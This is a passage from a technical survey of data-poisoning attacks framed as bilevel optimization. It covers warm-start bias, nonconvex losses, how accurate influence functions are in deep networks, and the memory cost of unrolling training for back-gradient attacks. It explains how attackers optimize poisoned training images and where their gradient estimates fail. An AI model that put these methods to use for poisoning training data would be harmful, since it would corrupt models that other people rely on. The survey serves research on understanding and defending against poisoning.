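The warm-start examples looked far better than the cold-start ones when evaluated with the model trained alongside them, but were nearly worthless with a new model. In a related experiment, Vicol and colleagues tuned a network that transforms training images, using only 50 training examples. On MNIST, the warm-start model reached 92.8% validation accuracy and the cold-start model 84.9%, but a new model trained with the warm-start transformation reached only 9.2%.

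In the two-weight model, the surrogate's weights still depend on earlier poisons. Suppose the attacker alternates between x = 1 and x = 0, and the surrogate trains to convergence each time from its current weights. Starting at (0, 0), the weights go to (1, 1), (2, 1), (1.5, 0.5), (2, 0.5) and (1.75, 0.25), and they approach (2, 0), which fits both versions of the poison. When the attacker settles on x = 1, the surrogate has w1 close to 2 because it has effectively trained on every poison the attacker tried. A victim who trains only on the final poison, starting from (0, 0), gets w1 = 1.

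An attacker who relies on warm starts could therefore badly overestimate how effective a poison is. But Vicol and colleagues didn't study poisoning, and their setting probably exaggerates the problem. Their synthetic examples made up the whole training set, so almost nothing constrained the inner weights. In an indiscriminate attack with a small budget, about 97% of the data is clean and fixed, which restricts where the weights can go. The inner models in their experiments were also linear or small, because a cold start needed 1,000 to 10,000 training steps after every change to the data.

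A final experiment used cold starts and varied the quality of the gradient. The optimizer adjusted the labels of 13 training points so that a linear model trained on them would pass through a single target point. Many sets of labels achieve this. Coarse gradients, from short series or heavy damping, led to different labels than accurate gradients did, but those labels still solved the problem. So a biased gradient can still be useful, at least when the outer problem has many good solutions. This was a mild test, because warm and cold starts respond alike when only the labels of a linear model change.

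### What nonconvexity adds

The two-weight loss is convex but not strictly convex. Everything that went wrong with it came from its many minima rather than from non-convexity.

Sudden jumps can occur even when the loss is convex. *On Finding Small Hyper-Gradients in Bilevel Optimization* (2023) gives an example in which the inner problem minimizes xy over y between 0 and 1. The solution is y = 0 when x is positive and y = 1 when x is negative. If the outer objective is x² + y², it drops abruptly from 1 to 0 as x rises through zero, where every y is equally good.

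A nonconvex loss can produce a jump without any ties. For example, if a single weight w has training gradient (w − x)(w² − 1), where the poison x lies between −1 and 1, the loss has minima at w = −1 and w = 1, separated by a maximum at w = x. Training that starts at w = 0 ends at w = 1 if x = −0.01 and at w = −1 if x = 0.01. The Hessian is positive at both minima, so the implicit formula applies. It gives dw/dx = 0, which is correct on either side of the jump because the minima don't move. But the poison does affect which minimum training reaches, and that effect can't be calculated from any derivative taken at a minimum.

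Nonconvex losses also have stationary points where training would never stay, and the implicit formula can apply there too. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Solve Bilevel Optimization with Nonconvex Lower Levels, We Need Second-Order Stationarity*, give an example of how this can mislead. Their inner loss is ¼w⁴ − ½xw², and the outer problem is to minimize (x − 2)² + w². At x = 2, w = 0, the inner gradient and the outer objective are both zero, but w = 0 is a local maximum of the inner loss whenever x is positive. After any small change in w, training moves it to √2 or −√2, which raises the outer objective to 2. The lowest outer objective achievable at an inner minimum is 1.75, at x = 1.5. Four existing methods that Zhang and colleagues tested settled on stationary points that weren't minima.

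The attacker is more likely than the victim to end up at a saddle point. Gradient descent reaches a local minimum from almost every starting point, as Arbel and Mairal note, so an ordinary training run is unlikely to converge to a saddle. But an attacker who solves directly for a zero gradient may find a saddle, where the gradient is also zero. Negative curvature also breaks the standard conjugate gradient method.

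### What the theory assumes, and what networks do

Much recent theory replaces strong convexity with the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition:

L(w) − L_min ≤ ‖g(w)‖² / (2μ), for some fixed μ > 0.

Under this condition, the gradient can be small only where the loss is close to its minimum, so every stationary point is a global minimum. This rules out saddle points and local minima that aren't global, but it doesn't determine which global minimum training will reach. The two-weight loss satisfies the condition at x = 1 with μ = 2, yet different training seeds still give different directions for moving the poison.

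*Superquantile–Gibbs Relaxation for Minima-selection in Bilevel Optimization* (Masiha, Shen and colleagues, 2025) points out that if a smooth loss satisfies the PL condition everywhere, its minima form either a single point or an unbounded set. The paper instead assumes the PL condition only near the minima, along with other conditions that make the minima one connected, bounded surface. Under these assumptions, the outer objective is continuous but not necessarily differentiable, with either the optimistic or the pessimistic rule.

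A follow-up paper, *Select-then-differentiate* (Masiha, Shen and colleagues, 2026), shows that the gradient exists under the optimistic rule whenever one point on the surface is uniquely best for the leader. The gradient then follows from the pseudo-inverse at that point. When two distant points tie, a small change in the data can switch the choice from one to the other, which puts a kink in the objective. One of the paper's examples has infinitely many kinks in an arbitrarily small interval.

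Finding the best point on the surface takes a lot of computation. In the worst case, the number of evaluations needed to locate it to accuracy ε grows like (1/ε)^k, where k is the dimension of the surface. With k = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is already ten billion evaluations. For the network at the start of this section, k was about 9.6 million. The large-scale experiments in *Select-then-differentiate* use an approximation that needs less computation, but the guarantee does not cover it.

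Networks also violate the assumptions of the 2025 and 2026 theorems, which require the minima to be connected and bounded and allow no saddles. The smallest deep network has one weight in each of two layers and multiplies its input by w1·w2. When it is trained on the input 1 with label 1, its loss is ½(w1·w2 − 1)². The minima form two separate curves that extend to infinity, and there is a saddle at (0, 0), so this network violates all three conditions. Many larger networks use activation functions with kinks, so their losses also lack the continuous second derivatives that the theorems require. With the usual cross-entropy loss and no weight decay, a network that classifies every training image correctly can always reduce its loss by scaling up its last layer, so the loss has no minimum.

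*Bilevel gradient methods and the Morse parametric qualification condition* (Bolte, Lê and colleagues, 2025) allows the training loss to have many separate minima and saddles but requires an invertible Hessian at each one. Each stationary point then moves along its own smooth path as the data change, and a gradient method can follow one of them. An overparameterized network doesn't meet this condition because its minima have flat directions, which make the Hessian singular.

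Jiang, Li and colleagues prove that, for almost every setting of the data, adding an arbitrarily small linear term to the loss can remove the flat directions by making the Hessian invertible at every stationary point. In the two-weight example, this holds only because there are no stationary points left to check. Nearly any linear term tilts the flat line, so the loss falls forever along it. Jiang and colleagues also show that the result can't always be extended to every setting of the data. If a loss goes from three stationary points to one as the data vary, some of those points must merge or vanish along the way, and small perturbations can't prevent it. A valley can disappear at such a bifurcation, and the weights then move somewhere else.

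Arbel and Mairal's analysis is closer to real networks because it allows flat sets of minima, but it requires those sets to keep their dimension and shape when the data change. If a change in the data turns part of a set into a saddle, the outcome of training can shift abruptly.

Zhang and colleagues drop most of these structural assumptions and instead perturb the inner weights to escape saddle points. But their method continues from the previous weights after every outer step and adds a multiple of the identity to the Hessian. It therefore computes a damped warm-start response, which is the wrong response for a victim who trains from scratch.

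The fixed-algorithm model of Jiang, Li and colleagues is the closest of these formulations to such a victim, but it makes the outer objective generally discontinuous. They handle the jumps by averaging the objective over small random changes to the leader's choice, and prove that their method converges for the averaged version. The proof assumes that the follower trains with a form of Newton's method, which uses the Hessian at every step. In their test on a neural network, they tuned only the strength of its weight penalty. A poisoner, however, may have millions of pixel values to choose, and the victim almost certainly uses something closer to gradient descent.

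## How accurate are influence functions in deep networks?

Deep networks violate the assumptions of the convex theory, but the formula might still be roughly right for them. Researchers have mostly tested this with influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if its training data changed slightly. These researchers usually wanted to explain predictions or find mislabelled examples, but a poisoner can use the same estimates.

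### Up-weighting a point and altering it

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, consider two kinds of change. In the first, one training point z counts slightly more than the others, so training minimizes the average loss on all n points plus ε times the loss on z. The trained weights then shift at the rate

dw*/dε = −H⁻¹ g_z,

where g_z is the gradient of the loss on z and H is the Hessian of the average training loss. Removing z is the same as setting ε to −1/n, so the predicted shift in the weights after removal is H⁻¹ g_z / n. Multiplying this shift by the gradient of the loss on a test image gives the predicted change in that loss.

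The earlier ridge regression example shows how accurate the estimate is on a convex model. With the poison at (1, −1), training ended at w = 4/7. The example adds the losses instead of averaging them, so removing the poison lowers its weight by 1. The poison's gradient is 11/7 and the Hessian is 7, so the formula predicts that w will rise by 11/49, or 0.224. Retraining without the poison gives w = 5/6, a rise of 0.262. The estimate is too small because it uses the Hessian of 7, which includes the poison's curvature, while the Hessian without the poison is 6.

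The second kind of change replaces a training point z with an altered version z′. Koh and Liang treat this as moving weight gradually from z to z′, which shifts the trained parameters at the rate −H⁻¹(g_z′ − g_z). Since only the weight moves gradually, z′ can be very different from z and even have another label. When the alteration is a tiny change to some pixels, the expression reduces to the implicit formula that Biggio and colleagues and Mei and Zhu had already used against convex models.

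In Koh and Liang's formula for logistic regression, a training point's influence is proportional to the probability that the model gives to the wrong label, so badly fitted points have the most influence. The inverse Hessian also magnifies a point's influence in directions where the other training points vary little, because they constrain the model's parameters less in those directions.

### An attack on frozen features

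Koh and Liang used the second kind of influence in a targeted attack on Inception v3, a published image network that they had adapted to tell dogs from fish using 900 training images of each. They picked a test image that the model classified correctly and computed how changing each pixel of one training image would affect the loss on the test image. They then moved every pixel of the training image by a fixed amount in the direction that increased this loss, retrained the model, and repeated this for 100 rounds.

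Koh and Liang separately attacked each of the 591 test images, out of 600, that the model originally classified correctly. Altering one of the 1,800 training images flipped the prediction in 335 cases (57%). Altering two flipped 77% of the predictions, and altering ten flipped all but one. In another test, they altered one training image to raise the average loss on 30 photographs of the same dog, which flipped the predictions for 16 of them.

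The attack achieved these impressive numbers against a victim that retrained only the top layer of the network. The other layers were frozen, so a given image always produced the same features. As Koh and Liang point out, training such a model amounts to logistic regression on those features. The victim's training problem was therefore convex, although the attacker had to differentiate through the whole network to see how pixels affect features. The attack shows that the convex method can work on deep features, but leaves open whether it works when the victim trains the features too.

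The altered images also had to round to the same 8-bit values as the originals, so saving them in an ordinary image file, which stores colours as whole numbers from 0 to 255, would erase the attack. Such tiny changes worked because the frozen network amplified them. The training images moved by less than 1% of the average distance between an image and the centre of its class when measured in pixels, but by about that full distance when measured in the final features. The attack pushed the features in directions where the training data varied little, and Koh and Liang expected the attack to become harder with more training data.

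Koh and Liang also ran one test on a small network in which they trained all 2,616 weights, using 10% of MNIST. Training hadn't converged, and the Hessian had negative curvature, so they added damping. For the 100 most influential training images, the predicted and actual changes in test loss had a Pearson correlation of 0.86, where 1 means a perfect rising line and 0 means no linear relationship. This was encouraging, but the network was very small, and they measured the actual changes by continuing training from the existing weights after removing each image, instead of retraining from scratch.

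### Testing larger networks

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested whether this success extends to other networks. They mostly used the same kind of test. They picked a test image, found the training points with the largest estimated influence on it, removed them one at a time, and continued training briefly from the existing weights. They then compared the estimated and actual changes in loss, reporting both Pearson correlation and Spearman correlation, which compares only the rankings.

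Basu and colleagues began with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, because a network trained on it can be small enough for them to compute the exact Hessian. For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the Spearman correlation was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Adding layers also lowered it, considerably so by a depth of eight. Deeper networks had sharper curvature, which they suggest makes a first-order estimate less accurate. Replacing the exact inverse Hessian with the usual sampled approximation made the results only slightly worse, so the approximation wasn't the main source of error.

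The next table shows Spearman correlations for larger image networks trained with weight decay. VGG and ResNet are families of deep networks, and the number in each name is the depth in layers. Each entry covers the 40 training images with the highest estimated influence on a single test image, either the one with the highest loss or one with a median loss.

| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
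|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network (2,600 weights) | 0.87 | 0.82 | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet (44,000 weights on MNIST) | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

Estimates generally got worse with depth and were usually better for the test image with the highest loss. Weight decay had a less consistent effect than the Iris result suggests. On CIFAR-10, removing weight decay cut the correlation for the highest-loss image from 0.69 to 0.09 in LeNet, but raised it from 0.42 to 0.69 in ResNet-18 and slightly in both VGG networks.

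Accuracy also depended on which training points were tested. On the small MNIST network, estimates were good for the 100 most influential training images, although the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image. Estimates were much worse for training images near the 30th percentile of influence. Tests that check only the most influential points therefore overstate the accuracy of influence functions for a typical point.

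Influence functions did even worse on ImageNet. For a ResNet-50 with 25.5 million weights, both correlations were below 0.15 for each of two test images. But Basu and colleagues found that the "actual" changes were unreliable too. When they trained the same model for two more epochs (passes through the data) without removing anything, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679. The effect of removing one of more than a million training images is probably tiny by comparison.

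### Doubts about the tests

In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) argue that the validation procedure may be at fault. They repeated the Iris experiment 50 times with different random starts and found no statistically significant effect of depth or width on the correlation. They suspect that Basu and colleagues mistook random variation for an effect of network size.

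However, Epifano and colleagues changed the original experiment by computing influence from only the last layer's weights and retraining only that layer after removing a training point. This makes the inner problem convex, as in Koh and Liang's attack. Depth should matter less when all but one of the layers stay fixed, so the result is weak evidence about a victim who trains the whole network. In their own tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the influence estimates became much less accurate as the networks grew, consistent with Basu and colleagues' findings.

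Their criticism of Spearman correlation is more convincing. They show two cases that both score about 0.85. In one, the estimates differ from the actual changes only in scale, and in the other they are far off. Spearman correlation compares only rankings, so it can't show whether the estimates have the right size or even the right sign. If the actual changes in loss are −3, −2 and −1 and the estimates are 1, 2 and 3, the Spearman and Pearson correlations are both 1, although every sign is wrong. An attacker who trusted these estimates would move the test loss the wrong way every time.

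Epifano and colleagues also question retraining from the trained weights instead of from scratch. During the extra training, the test loss settled smoothly on Iris but jumped around on MNIST, which they take as a sign that the MNIST model had left its original minimum. Basu and colleagues had found only small differences in the weights and correlations between the two kinds of retraining, but Epifano and colleagues doubt that this holds for large networks and datasets. They conclude that the tests are too flawed to show whether influence functions work.

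### Five sources of disagreement

Bae and colleagues reached a more specific diagnosis by building a chain of training problems between actual retraining and the influence estimate, with one change at each link. The change at each link accounts for one part of the disagreement:

- The warm-start gap is the difference between retraining from the original starting weights and continuing from the trained weights.
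- The proximity gap comes from damping.
- The non-convergence gap arises because the original training stopped early. Further training would have changed the model even with no change to the data.
- The linearization error comes from following a curved response along a straight line.
- The solver error comes from approximating the product of the inverse Hessian with a vector.

The ImageNet model illustrates the non-convergence gap, since its test loss fell by 0.679 during two extra epochs. Bae and colleagues call the first three terms gaps because they come from answering a different question, while the last two are errors in computing the answer.

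They measured each term as the average distance between two networks' outputs on the training data. In each experiment, they removed 20 randomly chosen training points, one at a time. They tested logistic regression, simple networks, an autoencoder (a network that compresses and reconstructs images), four convolutional image networks and a small language model. For logistic regression, all five terms were small. For the neural networks, the three gaps dominated, and in most of these networks the last two terms were at least ten times smaller. The non-convergence gap was the largest term for the language model, which had trained for only ten epochs.

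What influence functions approximate instead is the solution of the altered training problem from the previous section, which starts at the current weights w_now and minimizes

(average change in predictions) − ε × (loss on z) + (λ/2)‖w − w_now‖².

The first term uses the Bregman divergence, which for the usual losses has the same effect as training on the original images with the labels replaced by the current model's predictions. The current model is therefore optimal when ε = 0, even if its training stopped early, so any change in the parameters is a response to removing z. Bae and colleagues call the solution the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF).

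They compared the influence estimates with three kinds of actual result on 10% of MNIST. Each entry gives the Pearson correlation followed by the Spearman correlation.

| Actual result | Two hidden layers | LeNet | AlexNet | VGG13 | ResNet-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from the original start | −0.55 / 0.01 | −0.19 / 0.12 | −0.16 / −0.08 | 0.45 / −0.07 | 0.09 / −0.06 |
| Continuing from trained weights | 0.22 / 0.35 | 0.32 / 0.25 | 0.51 / 0.58 | −0.28 / −0.51 | 0.02 / 0.09 |
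| PBRF | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.93 / 0.52 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.98 / 0.77 | 0.81 / 0.76 |

With so few removals, each correlation is imprecise, so the negative ones don't show that the estimates are consistently wrong in direction. But the first row, which is the one that matters for a victim who trains from scratch, shows no sign of a useful relationship. These correlations are also lower than those of Basu and colleagues, partly because randomly chosen training points have less influence than the top 40.

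Bae and colleagues also varied the setup on a simple network trained on 10% of MNIST. Longer training reduced the non-convergence gap. Wider networks had a smaller linearization error, whereas Basu and colleagues had concluded that width was harmful. More weight decay reduced every term. More damping reduced the linearization and solver errors but widened the proximity gap, so an attacker can't remove all the disagreement by tuning the damping.

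### What a poisoner needs from the estimate

A poisoner needs a direction in which to move the poisoned pixels, not a prediction of the effect of removing a training image, and even a fairly inaccurate direction can be useful. Suppose the attacker moves every pixel by the same amount, as Koh and Liang did, and all the slopes have the same size. If 55% of the estimated signs are right, the step gains 10% of what a perfect step would.

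Correlations of 0.2 or 0.3 don't by themselves show that an attack will fail. They also don't show that 55% of the signs are right, because none of these studies compared an influence-based gradient with the actual slopes for a network trained from scratch. The errors also aren't random. In the two-weight example, the warm-start formula gave the wrong sign for one starting point. If the same bias recurs in every round, an attacker can move steadily in the wrong direction.

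An indiscriminate attacker also wants to raise the average loss on many images, whereas most of the tests used one test image at a time. Averaging might cancel some errors. Basu and colleagues averaged over eight test images on the small MNIST network and found a Pearson correlation of 0.91 and a Spearman correlation of 0.78. In a similar test with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the correlations were only 0.15 and 0.11.

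Influence functions can also underestimate the effect of a poisoned image that the network has fit closely. In the logistic formula, a point's influence is multiplied by one minus the probability the model assigns to its label. Large networks can fit even mislabelled images almost perfectly by the end of training. If the model assigns a poisoned image's label a probability of 0.999, this factor is 0.001. The inverse Hessian might compensate when it is undamped, because curvature also shrinks as confidence grows, but with damping the estimated influence can be close to zero even if the image strongly affected earlier training.

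### Changing many points together

In principle, a gradient can handle any number of points, because for very small changes the effect of moving 1,000 images together is exactly the sum of the effects of moving each one. Interactions between images appear only with larger steps, so they limit how far the attacker can move the images before recomputing the gradient.

Ridge regression with ten copies of the point (1, 1) shows how large the interactions can become. With the same penalty as before, training gives w = 10/11. The influence formula predicts that removing one copy will lower w by 0.0083, and the actual drop is 0.0091. For nine copies, the predicted drop is 0.074 and the actual drop is 0.409. The formula underestimates the drop because each copy has little effect on w while the others remain. With 100 copies, the prediction for removing three is only about 3% too small. The formula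 can therefore stay accurate for an attack with a 3% budget if many clean points constrain each direction. It will fail sooner in a direction that only a few clean points constrain, and a good attacker is likely to look for such directions.

Basu and colleagues report that group estimates are fairly accurate for linear and convex models even when the model changes substantially. One remedy for larger groups is to add the next term of the approximation, which includes interactions between points. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, found that adding this term made the estimates correlate better with actual retraining for linear models across various group sizes and types.

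There is less evidence on networks, and it is less encouraging. In preliminary tests of group removal, Basu, Pope and Feizi found accurate estimates for small groups on Iris and poor ones for larger groups. For a ResNet-18, the correlation across group sizes ranged from 0.01 to 0.21 on MNIST and from 0.01 to 0.18 on CIFAR-100. Bae and colleagues found that removing more of the data sharply increased the linearization error and widened the warm-start gap. An attacker can reduce the linearization error by taking smaller steps, but this doesn't help with the warm-start gap, because that gap affects the gradient itself.

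### Where accuracy stands in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has focused on language models, where multiplying by the inverse Hessian even once takes a lot of computation. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) compared three shortcuts on GPT-2-style models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). GradSim ignores curvature and compares gradients directly. TrackStar estimates curvature from compressed gradients. K-FAC approximates the curvature of each layer with two much smaller matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full Hessian block has a trillion entries, while the two matrices together have two million.

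Sindlinger and colleagues first removed all sentences with a certain property, such as a grammatical construction or a pair of names that together express a fact, from the training data. They then trained one model on the full data and another on the filtered data. They kept only the test sentences that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, and checked whether influence functions ranked the removed sentences near the top. For each test sentence, they subtracted the influence on an incorrect version from the influence on the correct one, which helps to isolate the property.

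With the largest models, the share of the top ten training sentences that had the property varied widely between properties. It reached 86% for sentences like "There are few cars", but was at most 30% for reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself", where a standard keyword search scored 100%. For facts, it was at most 35% with one training corpus and at most 26% with the other. K-FAC did best on grammar, TrackStar on facts, and GradSim was consistently the weakest.

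Many of the other highly ranked sentences were still relevant, such as "The boy hurt his knee", which could help a model learn the reflexive. Influence functions at this scale therefore provide information about which data matter. But finding relevant sentences is easier than predicting an edit's effect, and the study didn't test whether the scores predict the size or sign of the change after removing the top-ranked sentences. It also rescaled all gradients to the same length, which discards information about the size of each effect. A poisoner who moves many points at once needs that information.

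The filtered models also show how hard it is to predict the effect of a coordinated change. One model had seen enough evidence for 601 of the test facts. Filtering out the supporting sentences lowered accuracy on these facts by only 3.7 percentage points, or about 22 facts, even though the filtered model lost 52 facts that the full model knew. If both counts use the same criterion, the filtered model must have gained about 30 others. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains to interference between facts, as when a model trained without sentences about Warsaw no longer confuses it with Prague when asked for the Czech capital. Some of the gains and losses may also be random, since the two models shared their initial weights but saw the data in different orders. The gains offset part of the damage an indiscriminate attacker does.

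Better curvature estimates also have only a limited effect on the problem Bae and colleagues identified. They reduce solver error, which was already among the smaller terms in the networks Bae and colleagues studied. Solver error may be larger in language models, where the approximations are cruder, so K-FAC can have a real advantage there. But even a perfect inverse Hessian at the final weights wouldn't remove the warm-start gap.

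Methods that differentiate through the training steps themselves can avoid that gap. Sindlinger and colleagues say that MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) and SOURCE (2024) could match actual retraining more closely, but they left both out of their comparison because the methods don't scale well to many test queries. A derivative through one training run accounts for that run's starting weights, data order and stopping time, so its accuracy applies to a fixed seed.

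If the victim trains with a new seed, the attacker needs to know the average effect over seeds. Sindlinger and colleagues cite 2025 work by Mlodozeniec and others as showing that the effect of removing one training point is highly sensitive to the randomness of retraining, but their own comparison used a single seed. The retraining test of Bae and colleagues kept the original starting weights and, for the length of the original run, the same data order, so a change of seed can't explain its poor correlations.

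Measuring a small average effect directly takes many training runs. Suppose a change to the data raises the test loss by 0.001 on average, while the loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05. With independent seeds, about 5,000 runs with the change and 5,000 without it would be needed just to make the random error as small as the effect. An effect ten times as large would need a hundredth as many runs.

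## What does it cost to differentiate through training?

Unrolling can avoid the warm-start gap that limits influence functions, but it takes far more memory and computation. Versions that use less are less accurate or work only with certain training procedures.

### The reverse pass

Let s_t be the state of training after t steps. For plain gradient descent, the state is just the weights. Many optimizers also use momentum: they move the weights along a running average of past gradients, called the velocity, so the state includes one velocity number per weight. Let z now stand for all the poisoned data. In the notation of Engstrom and colleagues, each training step is

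s_(t+1) = h_t(s_t, z).

The function h_t includes the step size, the batch of examples at step t and any random augmentation. After T steps, the attacker computes the validation loss J from s_T.

Let a_t be the gradient of J with respect to s_t. It describes how the final validation loss would respond if someone nudged the state at step t and then let training continue. The last one, a_T, comes straight from the validation images, and the chain rule gives each earlier one from the one after it:

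a_t = a_(t+1) (∂h_t/∂s_t).

The poison also enters each step directly, because h_t depends on z. The metagradient adds up these direct effects:

dJ/dz = the sum, over t from 0 to T − 1, of a_(t+1) (∂h_t/∂z).

The attacker therefore trains the model to the end, then works backwards from the last step to the first, updating *a* and adding one term to the sum at each step. A single reverse pass gives the slope for every pixel of every poisoned image, because all the slopes use the same *a*.

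For plain gradient descent with step size η, a step is h_t = w_t − η g(w_t, z), where g is the training gradient. The update for a becomes

a_t = a_(t+1) (I − ηH_t),

and each step adds −η a_(t+1) (∂g/∂z) to the metagradient. H_t is the Hessian of the training loss at w_t. Second derivatives appear because a training step already contains a gradient, and the attacker is differentiating it again. Software doesn't have to write out either matrix. It can take the dot product of g and a_(t+1), which is a single number, and differentiate that with respect to w and z. The computation then grows in proportion to T, just as training does. But it needs the value of w_t at every step, and by the end of training the earlier weights are gone unless the attacker saved them.

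The two-weight example from earlier shows why the early steps matter. The model trains on the input (1, x) with label 2, and the attacker wants to know how w1 responds to x at x = 1. With a step size of 0.5, gradient descent from (0, 0) reaches (1, 1) in one step and stays there in the second. Each step contributes −0.5 to the derivative, and the total of −1 is the correct slope for a victim who retrains from (0, 0). From (3, 0), each step contributes 0.25, and the total of 0.5 is again correct. In both cases, the last step's contribution matches the pseudo-inverse formula, and the first step adds the part that depends on where training began.

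### How much memory it takes

The simplest approach is to apply automatic differentiation to the whole training run, storing the intermediate result of every operation. Engstrom and colleagues say this would take terabytes even for a toy problem such as MNIST. A version that needs less storage saves only the state after each training step, then recomputes and differentiates one step at a time.

Storing only the training state at each step still takes a lot of space. A network with 11 million weights, about the size of a ResNet-18, has 22 million numbers in its state when it trains with momentum, or 88 MB at four bytes each. Storing every state from a run of 19,683 steps (about 123 epochs with 40,000 images in batches of 250) takes 1.7 TB, which fits on a large disk but not in a graphics processor's memory. For a model with a billion weights and the Adam optimizer, which keeps two running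 averages per weight, a run of the same length would take about 236 TB.

The attacker can avoid storing past states by computing derivatives forwards, alongside training. *Forward and Reverse Gradient-Based Hyperparameter Optimization* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2017) studied this option for settings such as the learning rate, where it allows adjustments while training is still under way. The method suits tuning a few settings, but it has to store and update the derivative of every weight with respect to every quantity the attacker controls. For 1,000 poisoned CIFAR-10 images and 11 million weights, this table has about 34 trillion entries and takes 135 TB. The attacker could compute it one column at a time, but that would mean more than three million passes through training, one for each pixel value.

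### Running training in reverse

Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015), in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, proposed recovering the earlier states by running training backwards from the final one. With momentum β, one training step is

v_(t+1) = βv_t − (1 − β)g_t and w_(t+1) = w_t + ηv_(t+1).

To undo the training step, the attacker subtracts ηv_(t+1) from the weights to get w_t, computes the gradient g_t there, and solves the first equation for v_t. With exact arithmetic, this needs no stored history.

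Maclaurin and colleagues report that the method "fails utterly" on a real computer. Solving for v_t means dividing by β at every step, which magnifies any rounding error. A typical rounding error in 32-bit numbers is one part in 17 million. With β = 0.9, these divisions alone make that error as large as the velocity itself after about 160 steps. The problem would persist in a more precise number format, because successful training brings different starting points together. This convergence makes the starting point irrelevant for a strongly convex loss, and it also leaves little information in the final weights about where the run began.

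Their solution is to store only the information that each step destroys. Suppose the computer represents a velocity as the whole number 1,237 and multiplies it by 9/10. It divides by 10, which gives 123 with a remainder of 7, and then multiplies by 9 to get 1,107. If it saves the 7, it can reverse the step exactly. It can also store a previously saved digit from 0 to 8 by adding it to the result, since dividing by 9 and rounding down still gives 123. On average, the method needs log₂(10/9), or about 0.15, extra bits per weight per step, compared with 32 bits for a stored number. In the example with 11 million weights, the history shrinks from 1.7 TB to about 4 GB.

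Maclaurin and colleagues used the method for nearly the reverse of poisoning. They started with ten blank images, one for each digit, and adjusted the pixels so that a model trained on those ten images would do well on 10,000 MNIST validation examples. Flipping the sign of the same derivative would produce images that make the model do worse.

The method restricts how the attacker can train. The weights and velocities have to be whole numbers with an implied decimal point. Engstrom and colleagues say large-scale training doesn't currently support this format. Every part of the optimizer also has to be reversible.

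### The back-gradient attack

Muñoz-González and colleagues applied this idea to poisoning in 2017. Their back-gradient algorithm trains a model for a fixed number of steps, then retraces them while accumulating the metagradient for one poisoned point. They used 200 steps for a network with one hidden layer of ten units.

They trained with plain gradient descent and listed it among the procedures that one can trace backwards, but Engstrom and colleagues say it isn't reversible. The two groups disagree partly about what counts as reversing. To undo a step exactly, the attacker would have to add back η times the gradient at the earlier weights, but those weights are what the attacker is trying to find. The published algorithm uses the gradient at the later weights instead. With a small enough step size, an exact reversal exists, but finding it means solving an equation at every step.

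In the ridge regression example, the gradient is 7w − 4, and with a step size of 0.1, three steps from w = 0 lead to 0.4, 0.52 and 0.556. Retracing them with the published rule gives 0.545, 0.527 and 0.496 instead of 0.52, 0.4 and 0. The error per step depends on the square of the product of step size and curvature. That product is unusually large here, at 0.7, so smaller steps would retrace the path much better. Strong convexity, which deep networks lack, also limits the harm from errors in the early weights, because the last few steps then determine nearly all of the metagradient.

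Muñoz-González and colleagues could easily have stored the states for the networks they attacked. The network with ten hidden units had fewer than 600 weights on the spam data, so 200 states would fit in half a megabyte. Their largest network had about 450,000 weights, so 1,000 states would take about 1.8 GB. Reversing training would have saved much more memory on larger networks, but training those would also have taken more steps, over which the rounding and retracing errors could grow.

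### Keeping only a few steps

The attacker can also save memory by stopping the reverse pass early. Keeping only the last 100 states in the 11-million-weight example takes 8.8 GB instead of 1.7 TB. MetaPoison, the targeted attack mentioned earlier, unrolls only two steps.

How much this loses depends on curvature. Near the end of a converged run, the last K steps capture a share of

1 − (1 − ηh)^K

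of the full response in a direction with curvature h. In the ridge example, five steps capture 99.8%. If ηh is 0.0001, as it might be in a nearly flat direction of a network's loss, 100 steps capture only 1%. This is the same calculation as the truncated series that Vicol and colleagues compared to damping. In a completely flat direction, truncation also removes any lasting effect of the early steps. In the two-weight example, dropping the first step leaves −0.5 and 0.25 instead of −1 and 0.5, so a truncated gradient can be a warm-start response in disguise.

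The attacker can instead shorten the training run itself and maximize the validation loss after, say, 100 steps. The gradient is then exact for the short run, but the best poison for 100 steps may not be the best one for 20,000. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, demonstrated a severe bias of this kind in tuning learning rates (step sizes). A smaller learning rate quickly lowers the loss because it damps the random jitter in steep directions. It also slows progress in flat directions, but that harm shows up only later. Tuning with a horizon of 100 steps produced learning rates that were too small by several orders of magnitude.

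Wu and colleagues also tried this on a simple quadratic loss with 1,000 dimensions and noisy gradients. Small learning rates gave the lowest loss after a fixed number of steps, but larger ones did better when the same runs continued for 50 more steps with a decaying learning rate. They proved that this bias disappears for a quadratic loss with only noise or only uneven curvature, but training a deep network normally involves both.

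These results are about learning rates, so they don't show how much a short horizon would weaken a poison, but poisoning could involve a similar trade-off. One poison might badly disrupt the first 100 steps, then lose its effect as the model keeps training on 97.5% clean data. Another might do little at first but gradually push the weights toward a worse model. An attacker with a horizon of 100 steps would pick the first.

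### Replacing training with a penalty

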